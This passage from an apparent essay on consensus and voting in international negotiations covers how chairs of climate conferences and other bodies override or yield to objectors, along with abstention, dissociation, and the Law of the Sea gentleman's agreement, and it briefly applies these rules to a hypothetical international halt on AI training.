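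In Raman's account of the Kyoto session, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who was chairing, replied that the record would reflect Bolivia's concerns. She said the text would be approved if there was no other opinion, and gavelled. Solón spoke again, telling her, "You cannot say there is consensus. You can only take note." He added that even the chair in Copenhagen had not gavelled a decision through. Espinosa answered that consensus did not mean unanimity, much less a right of veto, and that she could not disregard the request of 193 parties. The American envoy, Todd Stern, suggested that the practice had been "general agreement rather than consensus".

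Solón was right under the Legal Counsel's definition, since he had both objected and denied that there was consensus. Espinosa prevailed because hardly anyone wanted to support his objection. Delegates had been giving her standing ovations all night. Two explanations fit why so few backed him. Rietig and colleagues credit Espinosa's long consultations with every party before the conference. Raman, whose organisation sympathised with Bolivia, reports that many developing countries had doubts about the texts but feared another collapse after Copenhagen.

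Solón announced that Bolivia would apply to "all international bodies" to preserve the rules of consensus. The Cancún decisions took effect anyway. In June 2026, governments were negotiating over who should host the climate technology centre they had set up in 2010, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026).

### Doha and the lost session in Bonn

Russia was the next government to lose this argument, at the 2012 conference in Doha. The conference was considering an amendment to extend the Kyoto Protocol. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had hoped to earn billions from carbon credits for the fall in their emissions since the Soviet collapse, and the Doha decisions undermined those hopes. Russia asked to speak, with the support of the other two, but the Qatari chair, Abdullah Al-Attiyah, gavelled the amendment through without calling on Russia.

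He explained that he had adopted a majority decision and that more discussion would have been like "opening Pandora's box". This defence was odd because the decision was supposed to be by consensus. The amendment didn't need consensus, since three-quarters of the parties can amend the Kyoto Protocol by vote, but governments in the climate talks are extremely reluctant to vote, even when they are allowed to.

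Russia retaliated six months later, at the June 2013 session in Bonn, by demanding a new agenda item on how the talks make decisions. One of the negotiating bodies then spent the entire two weeks arguing about its agenda. When developing countries raised a point of order to get on with substantive work, the Polish chair, Tomasz Chruszczow, ruled that the debate should continue. They appealed, and he called for a show of hands. Very many delegations abstained, probably because they did not know what to do, and the ruling stood.

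The Russian delegate, Oleg Shamanov, told reporters, "Our process is very sick." Raúl Estrada, who had chaired the Kyoto negotiations, disagreed. He said that a chair has to feel consensus "in his guts" and that Russia was demanding the veto it was used to in the Security Council. An EU negotiator, Artur Runge-Metzger, predicted that future chairs would be much more careful and might allow a few more hours of talks before declaring consensus.

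Chairs were not noticeably more careful at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. Its president, Laurent Fabius, made Nicaragua wait for the floor until he had declared the Paris Agreement adopted.

### Montreal, Baku and Belém

The parties to the UN biodiversity convention have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance. Early on 19 December 2022, their conference in Montreal was about to adopt a global framework for protecting nature. The delegate of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said his country could not support the text because it did not create a biodiversity fund separate from the existing Global Environment Facility. Minutes later the chair, China's environment minister Huang Runqiu, declared the framework adopted. Cameroon and Uganda protested angrily, but the convention's legal adviser said the Congolese delegate had not formally objected, and the framework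 stood.

At the climate conference in Baku in November 2024, the chair, Mukhtar Babayev, gavelled through a goal of 300 billion dollars a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, then told the hall that he had ignored India's request to speak before the adoption. She said that India opposed the decision, but it stood.

A year later in Belém, Brazil, several governments made the same complaint, that André Corrêa do Lago had gavelled through a package of decisions while delegations were holding up their flags. Panama, Uruguay, Argentina and Paraguay rejected the list of indicators for measuring adaptation to climate change. Colombia objected to the decision on cutting emissions because it did not mention the transition away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Raman (2025), in *COP30 ends with delicate Belém Political Package amid last-minute drama*,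 add that Sierra Leone, Switzerland, Canada and the EU also criticised the indicators.

Down To Earth's *COP30* reported that Corrêa do Lago offered to note the concerns in the session report, but the objectors refused. According to Power Shift Africa's *REVEALED*, the Colombian delegate insisted, "It's an objection." Corrêa do Lago suspended the plenary for more than an hour. When he returned, he said he regretted that nobody had told him about the points of order, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Amazon action* (2025). He also blamed lack of sleep. The secretariat confirmed that gavelled decisions counted as adopted. The objectors were promised further work on both subjects in June 2026. Corrêa do Lago asked the secretariat to prepare guidelines to prevent a repeat.

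The other delegations were not sympathetic. Russia, which had wrecked a session in Bonn over the same treatment, told the objectors to stop behaving like children who wanted all the sweets, according to an AFP report carried by Terra Daily. India had protested in Baku when the chair gavelled past it, but in Belém it warned that reopening gavelled issues would set "a dangerous precedent", according to ThePrint's *Belém COP30 ends with a flutter*. Governments' views on the use of the gavel evidently depend a good deal on whether they like the text being adopted.

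### Antalya, November 2026

At the most recent climate conference, in Antalya, the chair yielded to objections to the Antalya Pact, a "cover decision", or broad political statement accompanying the conference's other decisions. Murat Kurum, the Turkish environment minister, had barely begun to introduce it when the EU asked for the floor and rejected it for leaving out fossil fuels. Panama, Vanuatu, Belize, the Marshall Islands, Norway and a few others also objected. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), an eyewitness account by the researcher Jen Iris Allan, corrects press reports that 130 countries had blocked the text. About that many had backed a letter asking for language on fossil fuels, but far fewer objected in the hall.

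The chair concluded, "I understand that there is no agreement on this text." People's Daily's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026), a Xinhua story, attributes the words to Kurum, but according to Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026), a vice-president from Azerbaijan was presiding at that point.

Kurum handled the African Group worse than he handled the objectors. The group was prepared to support the texts, though it criticised what they offered on finance. About a minute into the group's statement, Kurum cut off Ghana's environment minister to finish his own introduction. When the group raised a point of order, he seemed to Allan not to know how to respond. He later apologised, and the minister started again.

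Farhana Yamin, a climate lawyer, told Carbon Brief that the objection in Antalya was the first time states wanting more ambition had rejected the lowest common denominator. But Bolivia had done so in 2010. Bolivia was poor and objected alone, whereas the objectors in Antalya included the EU, which would have had to pay a large share of the adaptation finance the pact promised. The stakes were also lower in Antalya. Depledge described the pact to Carbon Brief as an "add-on", and the conference adopted several of the decisions it had to make, so the chair could drop the pact.

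### The Arms Trade Treaty conference

In March 2013, three months after Doha, governments met in New York to finish a treaty regulating the international arms trade. The conference's rules required consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected to the final text. Ebo and Prizeman recount that delegates then argued over whether overwhelming support could count as consensus despite the three objections, and some states strongly rejected the idea. The chair ruled that there was no consensus and that the conference could not adopt the treaty.

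On numbers alone, he had nearly as good a case for overruling as Espinosa. But he had rules that governments had actually adopted, and he had less to lose by applying them, because the treaty's supporters could take the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. Espinosa had no such alternative. A chair is under the most pressure to overrule an objector when no vote is available, and that is also when the objector has the best reason to think its objection is decisive.

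### Consensus minus one

The OSCE has an agreed rule for overriding an objector, so it does not have to rely on the chair's willingness to do so. In January 1992, in Prague, ministers of its predecessor, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), agreed that they could act without a state's consent if it committed "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of CSCE commitments. Diplomats call this "consensus minus one". The other states may only make political declarations or take other political steps that apply outside that state's territory. They used the rule the same year to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia, and did not use it again for decades.

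Under this rule, every state knows in advance whose objection will not count and on what grounds, whereas Bolivia found out at Cancún only when the chair brought down the gavel. The rule achieves this certainty by making the exception very narrow. All the other states still have to agree, so a single ally of the accused state can block use of the rule. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, Belarus could have blocked any attempt to use it against Russia.

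### Standing aside

Rietig and colleagues studied how chairs in the climate talks decide whether consensus exists, and asked whether there is a better way. They analysed the talks' official texts, reviewed the literature on international law and on facilitating meetings, and drew on observations of negotiations from 2009 to 2022.

Rietig and colleagues found that most chairs treat any expressed opposition as enough to block a proposal. In June 2019, for example, a co-facilitator in Bonn suggested moving a stalled discussion into a smaller format without observers. One negotiator opposed this without saying why, and the co-facilitator dropped the idea at once. Rietig and colleagues call this reading of consensus "unanimity", though nobody had to say yes. They also found that chairs occasionally ignore an open objection to a major decision, so delegations can't predict whether an objection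 will block a decision.

Their remedy is to ask the objector to "stand aside", that is, to state its opposition and let the text pass. An earlier policy brief from the same project, Better Climate Governance's *Re-interpreting consensus* (2021), turns this into three questions for the chair to put:

1. Does the objector feel that the others have heard, understood and considered its views? If not, the discussion continues.
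2. Is it willing to state its concerns and stand aside? If so, there is consensus.
3. Is its objection serious enough to stop everyone else?

The chairs in Doha, Paris and Baku could have tried this without losing anything, but they avoided hearing the objection at all. A government that needs to show its voters that it fought might well accept the offer.

The brief's test for blocking a decision would not have solved the problem in Cancún. Under that test, an objector should block only if the decision would endanger something like the goal or integrity of the negotiations. Thinking that an agreement doesn't go far enough is not a sufficient reason, and the brief gives Bolivia as its example. But Solón had told the conference that the warming implied by the text could mean "genocide and ecocide". If he was right, the text did endanger the goal of the negotiations. Someone has to decide whether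 an objection is that serious, and if the objector decides, a determined government will always say yes. Rietig and colleagues concede that no interpretation of the rules can stop a party intent on obstruction.

The study is stronger on ordinary practice than on the famous cases. Its list of observed conferences does not include Cancún or Doha, so its account of those nights relies on other people's work. It also does not count how often chairs yielded to objections and how often they overruled them.

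### What lets a ruling stand

| Conference | Objectors | What the chair had heard before ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen 2009 | Six states | Open opposition | Text only noted |
| Cancún 2010 | Bolivia | Repeated, explicit objections | Adopted |
| Doha 2012 | Russia, with Belarus and Ukraine | A request for the floor | Adopted |
| Arms Trade Treaty 2013 | Iran, North Korea, Syria | Formal objections | Not adopted |
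| Paris 2015 | Nicaragua | A request for the floor | Adopted |
| Montreal 2022 | DR Congo | A statement that it could not support the text | Adopted |
| Baku 2024 | India | A request for the floor, by India's account | Adopted |
| Belém 2025 | Colombia, Panama and others | Raised flags, which the chair said he missed | Adopted |
| Antalya 2026 | The EU, Panama, Norway and others | Open opposition | Not adopted |

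In these nine cases, no chair overruled three or more states that had already objected out loud. Bolivia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each spoke in time but alone. Enough states objected in Belém to have stopped the decisions if they had got the floor a minute earlier. Clarity helps an objector less than one might expect, since Solón objected very clearly and was still overruled. Clarity did matter in Montreal, where the legal adviser could point out that no state had formally objected.

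Power does not always prevent a chair from overruling a state, and chairs have overruled both Russia and India. But overruling a powerful state can be more disruptive, since Russia was able to hold up an entire session afterwards in a way Bolivia could not. Powerful states can also change or block a text before the chair declares consensus. In Glasgow in 2021, China, India and South Africa objected to a "phaseout" of coal, and after a huddle in the plenary the text called for a "phase down". In Katowice in 2018, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States blocked a text that would have welcomed a major scientific report. The list of overruled states therefore understates the influence of large ones, whose objections chairs often settle before declaring consensus.

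A chair can most easily overrule an objector when the decision requires nothing of that state. The Cancún Agreements did not depend on Bolivia doing anything, and Nicaragua could decline to join the Paris Agreement. By contrast, Ebo and Prizeman argue that measures on possessing nuclear weapons will achieve little without the consent of the states that have them. A chair may not overrule an objector even when the decision requires nothing of it. The Arms Trade Treaty would have bound only the states that joined it, but the chair still let three objecting states stop it.

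The same logic would favour lifting a halt on AI training. If the chair overruled a government that wanted to keep the halt, the others could resume training, and the objector could do little to stop them unless it controlled something they needed, such as chip factories. If instead a halt was about to expire and the chair declared consensus to extend it over one government's objection, that government could start training the day after the halt was due to expire.

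### The complaint and the reply

Bolivia called the Cancún ruling a betrayal of the "core values of the UN". Its complaint rests on the equality of states, which means little if a chair can decide that one state's objection does not count. There is also no obvious limit to how many objections a chair can overrule. Depledge asks what happens if two countries object, or three, and whether it matters which ones. If the answer depends on the chair, every delegation has to guess whether its objection will count. A delegation that has been overruled also has less reason to cooperate later, and the best evidence for this is what happened in Bonn in 2013.

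The case for overruling a lone objector is that the objector also imposes its will on others, in this case 193 governments. Rietig and colleagues criticise the practice, but think that letting the Cancún Agreements fail would have done irreparable damage to talks already on "life support". Vihma (2011), in *A climate of consensus*, acknowledges that Cancún stretched the concept of consensus further than ever before in the climate talks, but argues that the UN process needs decisions of some substance to keep its legitimacy. The figure of 193 somewhat overstates support for the texts, since it includes every government that kept quiet for fear of another Copenhagen.

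Espinosa argued that consensus gives everyone the right to be heard, and that Bolivia had been heard. That is a reasonable defence of her decision, because Solón had explained his objections at length in several meetings. But it doesn't justify a chair who gavels to avoid hearing an objection, as Al-Attiyah did in Doha, or who misses one by not looking up, as Corrêa do Lago said he had in Belém.

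Governments have shown little interest in settling the matter. In Bonn in June 2026, they urged one another to "respect and support" the role of presiding officers. Russia had forced them to add decision-making to their agenda after Doha. In Antalya that November, governments failed to reach consensus on that item and postponed it to the next conference, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

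## Abstaining, staying away and dissociating

A government that doesn't support a decision but doesn't want to stop it can keep quiet, as Greece did over Kosovo. It can also distance itself from the decision by abstaining, leaving the room, or accepting the text and then disowning parts of it. The decision can pass in each case, but whether the government has to carry it out depends mainly on the body's rules.

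### Abstention at the Security Council

The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a decision on a matter of substance needs nine affirmative votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a resolution can pass when a permanent member abstains, although the text seems to require a yes from all five. Only a no from a permanent member counts as a veto.

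The practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto is almost as old as the Security Council. Sievers and Daws (2020) write in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access, draws attention* that the future permanent members gave the impression at the San Francisco conference of 1945, which wrote the Charter, that all five would have to vote yes. In private they were still debating the point and sometimes changed their positions. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate told the Council that he would abstain on a resolution on Spain because his negative vote would make it impossible to adopt, and the Council treated the resolution as adopted. The following year Britain abstained on a resolution about Indonesia and asked the other members not to treat this as a veto. The Council's president, a Syrian, replied that this was already "jurisprudence in the Security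 Council", and nobody challenged him.

South Africa challenged the practice in 1970. The Council had asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued occupation of Namibia in defiance of the UN. Twelve members had voted for the request and three had abstained, including Britain and the Soviet Union. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because these two permanent members had not concurred.

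The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). It presumed that a resolution was valid if the Security Council had followed its own rules and its president had declared the text adopted. It also found that for many years the Council's presidents, in their rulings, and its members, especially the permanent ones, had consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution. This practice had continued unchanged after states amended Article 27 in 1965, and UN members had generally accepted it. The Court reasoned that a member that abstains "does not signify its objection", and that a permanent member can stop a resolution simply by voting no.

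The Court loosely called this requirement "unanimity of the permanent members". The rule it described is closer to consensus among the five, combined with at least nine yes votes from the whole Council.

The objection that this rewrote the Charter was already in print. When states enlarged the Council from 11 members to 15, they amended Article 27 to require nine votes instead of seven but kept the words about concurring votes. Gross (1968), in *Voting in the Security Council*, presumed that they had tacitly agreed not to reopen the question of abstention. He also wrote that, to match the practice, Article 27 would have to require nine affirmative votes "without the negative vote of any of the permanent members". States never ratified that wording, and the Charter has its own procedure for amendments.

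In April 1966 the UN Security Council authorised Britain to use force, if necessary, to stop oil from reaching Southern Rhodesia through Mozambique, then a Portuguese colony. France and the Soviet Union abstained. Portugal and South Africa, which had a practical reason to complain, questioned whether the resolution was valid.

Gross had the stronger argument about the wording. The Court's remark that a permanent member need only vote no to block a resolution describes how the practice works, but it doesn't show that the text allows it. The stronger argument for the practice is that it was accepted. The clause exists to protect the permanent members, all five had abstained on resolutions that then passed, and none of them lost anything, because each could still vote no. Constantin Stavropoulos, the UN's Legal Counsel, wrote in 1967, in a passage that Gross quotes, that the practical effects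 were the same whether the practice was called interpretation or modification. He later represented the Secretary-General before the Court in the Namibia case. Outsiders such as Portugal did lose something, because a rule requiring all five permanent members to vote yes would have protected them better.

Enlargement also made it possible for a resolution to pass without a yes vote from any permanent member, which the drafters can't have expected. In the old Council a resolution needed seven votes and there were only six elected members, so at least one permanent member had to vote yes. A resolution now needs nine votes, which the ten elected members can supply on their own. In December 1973 all ten voted for a resolution on a Middle East peace conference. Four permanent members abstained and China did not take part, so the resolution passed without any votes from the members whose concurring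 votes the Charter requires.

A proposal needs nine yes votes, so seven abstentions defeat it even if nobody votes against it. Sievers and Daws list three drafts, in 1993, 1996 and 2000, that failed for lack of votes when four permanent members abstained.

A state that abstains is still bound by the decision. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a permanent member that abstains on binding sanctions has to apply them like every other member.

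Staying away is a separate legal question from abstaining, and the United Nations treats it as one in its record of practice under Article 27. The best-known case is from 1950, when the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council because the government in Taiwan held China's seat. During the boycott, the Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the invasion from the North. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have vetoed this if its delegate had been present. The Soviet government called the resolutions illegal, but other states acted on them, and its delegate returned in August.

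### Abstention in the European Union

The EU's treaties spell out the effect of abstaining, which the Security Council left to practice. Under Article 238(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, abstentions by members who are present or represented do not prevent the Council of the EU from adopting acts that require unanimity. "Unanimity" in the EU therefore means that nobody votes no. A government that abstains in the ordinary way is bound as if it had voted yes.

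The same abstention counts against a proposal when the Council decides by qualified majority. Suppose 14 governments vote for a proposal from the European Commission and the other 13 abstain. The proposal passes if the subject requires unanimity but fails if it requires a qualified majority, because at least 15 of the 27 states would then have to vote yes.

In foreign policy a government can go further and exempt itself. Under Article 31(1) of the Treaty on European Union, it can add a formal declaration to its abstention. Diplomats call this constructive abstention. The government then doesn't have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU as a whole. It must also avoid any action likely to conflict with the decision or obstruct it. In return, the other governments respect its position.

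The treaty limits how many governments can do this at once. A decision fails if the states making the declaration are at least a third of the members and have at least a third of the EU's population. The nine smallest states are a third of the members but have only about 4 per cent of the population, while Germany and France have about a third of the population but are only two states. The decision would still pass if either group made the declaration.

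Cyprus was the first to use the arrangement, in February 2008, when EU governments agreed to send police officers, judges and prosecutors to Kosovo, which was about to declare independence from Serbia. Cyprus, whose northern part had broken away with Turkish backing, did not want to encourage secession anywhere. It abstained with a declaration, and the mission went ahead without it. In 2022 Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are militarily neutral, did the same when the EU began paying for weapons for Ukraine. Their contributions went to supplies other than weapons.

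Constructive abstention suited these cases because the EU could act without the abstainers. For example, it could run a mission to Kosovo without Cypriot judges. Sanctions would be much harder to combine with an exemption, since goods and money could move through the exempt country.

### Hungary leaves the room

On 14 December 2023 the leaders of the EU's member states, meeting in Brussels as the European Council, had to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had opposed the idea for weeks. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, suggested that he leave the room. Orbán left, and the other 26 leaders approved the talks. He then posted a video calling this a bad decision that Hungary had not wanted to take part in.

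Leaving worked because the European Council decides by consensus unless the treaties provide otherwise, and a leader who has left the room cannot object. If the decision had required unanimity, the leader's absence would have raised a legal problem, because the treaty rule on abstention covers only leaders who are present or have asked a colleague to vote for them.

Orbán could have stayed in his seat and abstained, with the same result. Walking out let him tell Hungarians that he had no part in the decision, and it spared the other leaders a public failure. The day before, the European Commission had released about 10 billion euros that it had withheld from Hungary over concerns about the independence of the country's courts. The Commission denied that the two events were connected.

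The walkout gave Hungary no exemption, but Hungary had little need of one, because a candidate country negotiates with all the member states, which have to agree unanimously at many later stages and then ratify the result. Orbán pointed out the next day that Hungary could still stop the process. Hungary agreed to the formal start of talks in June 2024 and then refused to let them move on to the first group of subjects. On the night of the walkout, Orbán also blocked 50 billion euros of aid to Ukraine, this time by staying in the room and refusing to agree. The leaders did not approve the money until February 2024.

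A government risks less by leaving the room when it knows it will get another chance to object. Orbán would have had much less reason to leave if the decision that night had admitted Ukraine to the EU.

### Explaining and dissociating at the United Nations

UN disarmament bodies have no formal equivalent of constructive abstention, but states have improvised substitutes. The mildest is an explanation of position, or an explanation of vote if there has been a vote. This is a statement for the record, which states in the General Assembly can make before or after a decision. A government can use it to say which paragraph it dislikes, how it reads an ambiguous phrase, or why it gave way. The statement doesn't change the text or exempt anyone from it.

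A state that dissociates itself from a text, or from particular paragraphs of it, declares that it does not consider itself bound by the commitments there. Delegates also speak of "disassociating" or "distancing" themselves, and Ebo and Prizeman treat the three words as equivalent.

In July 2023 eleven states, including China, Iran and Russia, joined the consensus on a report by the UN working group on the security of information technology, but then reserved the right to "interpret or reject" any provisions that contradicted their national principles, policies, laws, regulations or values. Those terms seem to allow a government to drop almost any commitment.

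Dissociation usually has little legal effect because the texts create few legal duties. Most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. A state that dissociates itself escapes the expectation that it will comply. If a decision were legally binding, a declaration would not release a state from it unless the rules allowed that, as the EU's do. The problem hardly arises with treaties, because a state can join the consensus on the text and then never ratify it.

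A dissociation can also weaken the text for other states. UN negotiators reuse passages from earlier consensus documents as "agreed language", which saves them from arguing about the same sentence every year. Ebo and Prizeman note that a passage is less likely to get this status if it passed by a vote or if a state dissociated itself from the outcome.

That helps to explain why delegations argued in 2023 over whether to record the ammunition framework as adopted "by consensus" or "without a vote", the wording they finally agreed on. Russia and Belarus had dissociated themselves from the framework and the working group's recommendations, which they considered unbalanced. Russia also objected to references to gender and to treaties that not all states have joined.

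Russia wanted to let the text pass but also wanted the record to state that there was no consensus. Under the usual definition of consensus, it could not have both, because it had not formally objected to the text. But if Russia's denial of consensus amounted to a formal objection, as the UN Legal Counsel's 2002 memorandum would suggest, there was no consensus for the group to record. The phrase "without a vote" suited both sides because it was true on either view.

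Russia has maintained its dissociation. It abstained when the General Assembly voted on the resolution establishing the framework, and in June 2025 it told a preparatory meeting that it was not bound politically, let alone legally. It also said that it did not intend to comply with the framework, including its provisions on submitting reports.

Russia used dissociation as a threat before the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. It proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future, the summit's main document, and said it would distance itself from the Pact if the amendment failed. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the General Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. The threat did not sway the majority, which lost little when Russia distanced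 itself because the Pact created no obligations.

Ebo and Prizeman worry that dissociation encourages an "à la carte" approach, in which states pick the parts of an agreement they like. When diplomats bargain, one government accepts a paragraph it dislikes in return for another that it wants. If it can disown the paragraph it dislikes after the adoption and keep the one it wanted, the others have made a concession and received nothing for it, and they will be less willing to make one next time.

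The alternatives to dissociation may be worse, though. If the United States had not been able to dissociate itself from four paragraphs of the cybersecurity report in 2025, it might have blocked the whole report, or the other states might have had to delete the paragraphs. Ebo and Prizeman suggest distinguishing elements that are fundamental to the subject from more tangential ones. This would help in easy cases. A state that rejects a passing reference to the Sustainable Development Goals can still carry out a cybersecurity agreement, whereas Russia's refusal to submit reports removes part of what states are supposed to do under the ammunition framework. But states will disagree about what is tangential, and those that fought for the references to gender would not agree that these are.

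| What the state does | Effect on the decision | Is the state bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains at the Security Council | No veto, but one fewer possible yes | Yes, if the decision is binding |
| Abstains in the Council of the EU under unanimity | Does not block it | Yes |
| Abstains constructively in EU foreign policy | Does not block it, unless the declarations reach both one-third limits | It need not apply the decision but must not obstruct it |
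| Leaves the room at the European Council | Does not block consensus | Yes, with no exemption |
| Explains its position at the UN | Does not block it | As much as any other state |
| Dissociates itself at the UN | Does not block it | Not by its own account, and most such texts are not legally binding |

An exemption would be much less useful to a government that wanted to keep a halt on AI training. A decision to lift the halt would permit training without requiring it, so that government could keep its own laboratories idle without an exemption, though it would still face any risks from training elsewhere. If the decision were to *extend* a halt, an exemption would be very useful to a government with large data centres, but exempting a leading AI power would defeat the purpose of the extension. The EU, by contrast, can exempt Cyprus from a mission to Kosovo without losing much.

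### An option between yes and veto

Abstention can also carry information. A government that is unsure of its doubts may want to register them without blocking the decision, and a strict unanimity rule doesn't allow that. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) examines what a group loses as a result by comparing unanimity with majority rule plus a veto. Under unanimity, members vote yes or no, and a single no blocks the change. Under majority rule with a veto, they can vote yes, vote no or veto, and a change passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it.

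Any single member can block a change under both unanimity and majority rule with a veto. If all the members know what they want, the two rules give the same result, because anyone who would lose from the change blocks it. The results differ when members share a goal but each has only part of the evidence about whether the change would serve it. In one model of this situation, majority rule with a veto is Pareto superior to the unanimity rules in common use, meaning it makes some members better off and none worse off.

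Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested this on students at the University of Bonn. They ran 48 sessions of 18 students. In each of 50 rounds, a computer divided the 18 into two groups of nine and secretly picked a blue or a red jar for each group, with equal probability. Each student saw one ball from the jar and could not talk to the others. The group then voted on the jar's colour, and each member earned 100 points if the group's answer was right and 10 if it was wrong. Red stood for the status quo, so if a student blocked blue, the group's answer was red.

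In the main setting, 70 per cent of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. If everyone under unanimity votes for the colour they saw, a student with a red ball can change the result only when the other eight all vote blue, which means there are eight blue balls and one red. Each blue ball multiplies the odds of a blue jar by 7/3, and the red ball cancels one of them, so the odds are (7/3)⁷, or about 377 to 1. The student should therefore ignore the red ball and vote blue. But if everyone with a red ball does this, nobody can tell from the votes what the students saw. In the model's equilibrium, students with a red ball vote blue 77 per cent of the time and block 23 per cent of the time.

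The group does even worse if everyone ignores this reasoning and votes honestly. It then chooses blue only when all nine balls are blue, which happens 4 per cent of the time even when the jar is blue (0.7⁹).

The actual students fell between the two patterns, blocking 47 per cent of the time when they had a red ball. About 31 per cent of them always blocked in that case, and 41 per cent never did. Under majority rule with a veto, students with a red ball could vote for red without blocking. They did so about 95 per cent of the time and used the veto only 2 per cent of the time.

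The table gives the share of wrong group decisions in the last 25 rounds, after the students had had time to learn the game.

| Rule | Both colours equally informative | One red ball should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Simple majority, no veto | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Majority with a veto, relabelled | 36.3% | 15.7% |

When the balls were equally informative, groups made three times as many mistakes under unanimity as under majority rule with a veto. Almost all the extra mistakes were failures to choose blue when most of the balls were blue. When most were red, groups made almost no mistakes under either rule.

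The second column comes from a setting in which 99 per cent of the balls in the blue jar were blue, but only 30 per cent of those in the red jar were red. A single red ball was therefore strong enough evidence to make red the better answer, even against eight blue ones. Unanimity did slightly better than majority rule with a veto, though the difference was not statistically significant. Simple majority did badly because eight members could outvote the one who had seen a red ball.

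The last row shows how much the names of the options mattered. Bouton and colleagues kept the rule but renamed the choices "blue", "abstain" and "red", with "red" as the veto. They named this version after the EU's constructive abstention. In the main setting, students with a red ball vetoed 28 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, apparently because many picked the colour they had seen. The rule's advantage over unanimity disappeared. They doubt that a new label would confuse experienced diplomats.

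### From students to governments

The laboratory version named after constructive abstention only partly resembles the EU's. In the laboratory, an abstention counted against the proposal and exempted nobody from the result. In the EU, an ordinary abstention does not prevent unanimity, so a proposal could pass with one yes and 26 abstentions. The Security Council is a closer match for majority rule with a veto, at least for its permanent members. They can block a resolution by voting no, or abstain, which withholds one of the nine yes votes it needs but does not block it alone.

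The students also had an easier problem than governments do, because they all wanted the same answer and saw after each round whether they had been right. Governments want different things and may decide a question only once. As Bouton and colleagues acknowledge, a member that prefers the status quo for its own reasons will block under either rule, so the third option would not have stopped India from blocking at the WTO.

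The ban on talking matters even more. If members with a shared goal can talk first, they can pool their evidence under either rule, and the advantage of the third option disappears. An earlier experiment by Goeree and Yariv found that discussion before the vote greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule. Bouton and colleagues reply that members who differ enough in how much they fear each kind of mistake have reasons to withhold information, which makes the third option useful again. That describes many negotiations between governments. Still, an experiment in which students could not talk gives limited support for their suggestion that bodies now using unanimity should switch. They include NATO among those bodies, but its members spend weeks telling one another their doubts before a text enters the silence procedure.

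Governments deciding whether to lift a halt on AI training might well hold different evidence, such as secret intelligence or the results of their own tests. Choosing red would mean keeping the halt. The students lost the same amount for either mistake, but lifting a halt too early could do far more damage than keeping it too long, and unanimity rarely led the students to the equivalent of lifting too early. It also did well when one member had decisive evidence, as a government that had discovered a serious danger would. The third option would be most useful if many governments had mild doubts, because enough ordinary no votes would keep the halt in place without any government having to hide its doubts or block the decision alone.

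## The vote held in reserve: the Law of the Sea gentleman's agreement

Some bodies seek consensus but allow a vote once their members have formally given up on reaching it, so a lone objector can delay a decision but can't block it for good. The best-known example is the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which met between 1973 and 1982 to write a single treaty on navigation, fishing, pollution, coastal waters and deep-sea mining. The conference went more than eight years without voting on a question of substance, then held four such votes in the last week of April 1982.

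### Outvoted or held up

The developing countries could have won almost any vote at the conference. Their caucus, the Group of 77, had well over 100 members, and 157 states attended the 1982 session, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Report on the Participation by the IOC Representative in the Eleventh Session* (1982). But the maritime powers, with the United States and the Soviet Union often on the same side, had most of the warships and long-distance fishing fleets. A treaty they refused to join would have changed little at sea. A United Nations anniversary article (2014) says the conference expected that a simple majority vote would not produce "a lasting legal regime".

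Requiring everyone's consent was risky too. The participants included landlocked countries, archipelagos and states along narrow straits, and each could have held up the treaty to get something it wanted.

Two earlier conferences had shown how voting could fail. The first, in 1958, produced four separate conventions, and states joined the ones they liked. The second, in 1960, tried to settle how far a country's territorial waters extend. A compromise failed with 54 votes in favor and 28 against, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed.

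The issues were also linked. A naval power might accept wide fishing zones for coastal states in return for free passage through straits. If the conference had voted on one article at a time, a majority could have approved the fishing zones and then rejected free passage.

### The understanding of 1973

On 16 November 1973 the UN General Assembly recorded an understanding that delegates called the gentleman's agreement. The text appears in the United Nations' *13th plenary meeting* (1973), a summary record from the first session of the Law of the Sea conference. Under the agreement, because the problems of the oceans are closely related and the treaty should win the widest possible acceptance, the conference should make every effort to reach agreement on substance by consensus, with "no voting on such matters until all efforts at consensus have been exhausted". The text left the conference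 to work out how to do this.

The first session, in December 1973, failed to settle the rules of procedure. On its last day the president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, proposed informal talks in the new year and a decision on the rules by 27 June 1974, "if necessary by voting". The conference agreed, and on Argentina's proposal also decided that a simple majority would be enough unless members decided the question was important enough to need two-thirds. The American delegate complained that the conference seemed resigned to solving its procedural problems by voting. Amerasinghe replied that the deadline would "stimulate the Conference to reach a consensus agreement".

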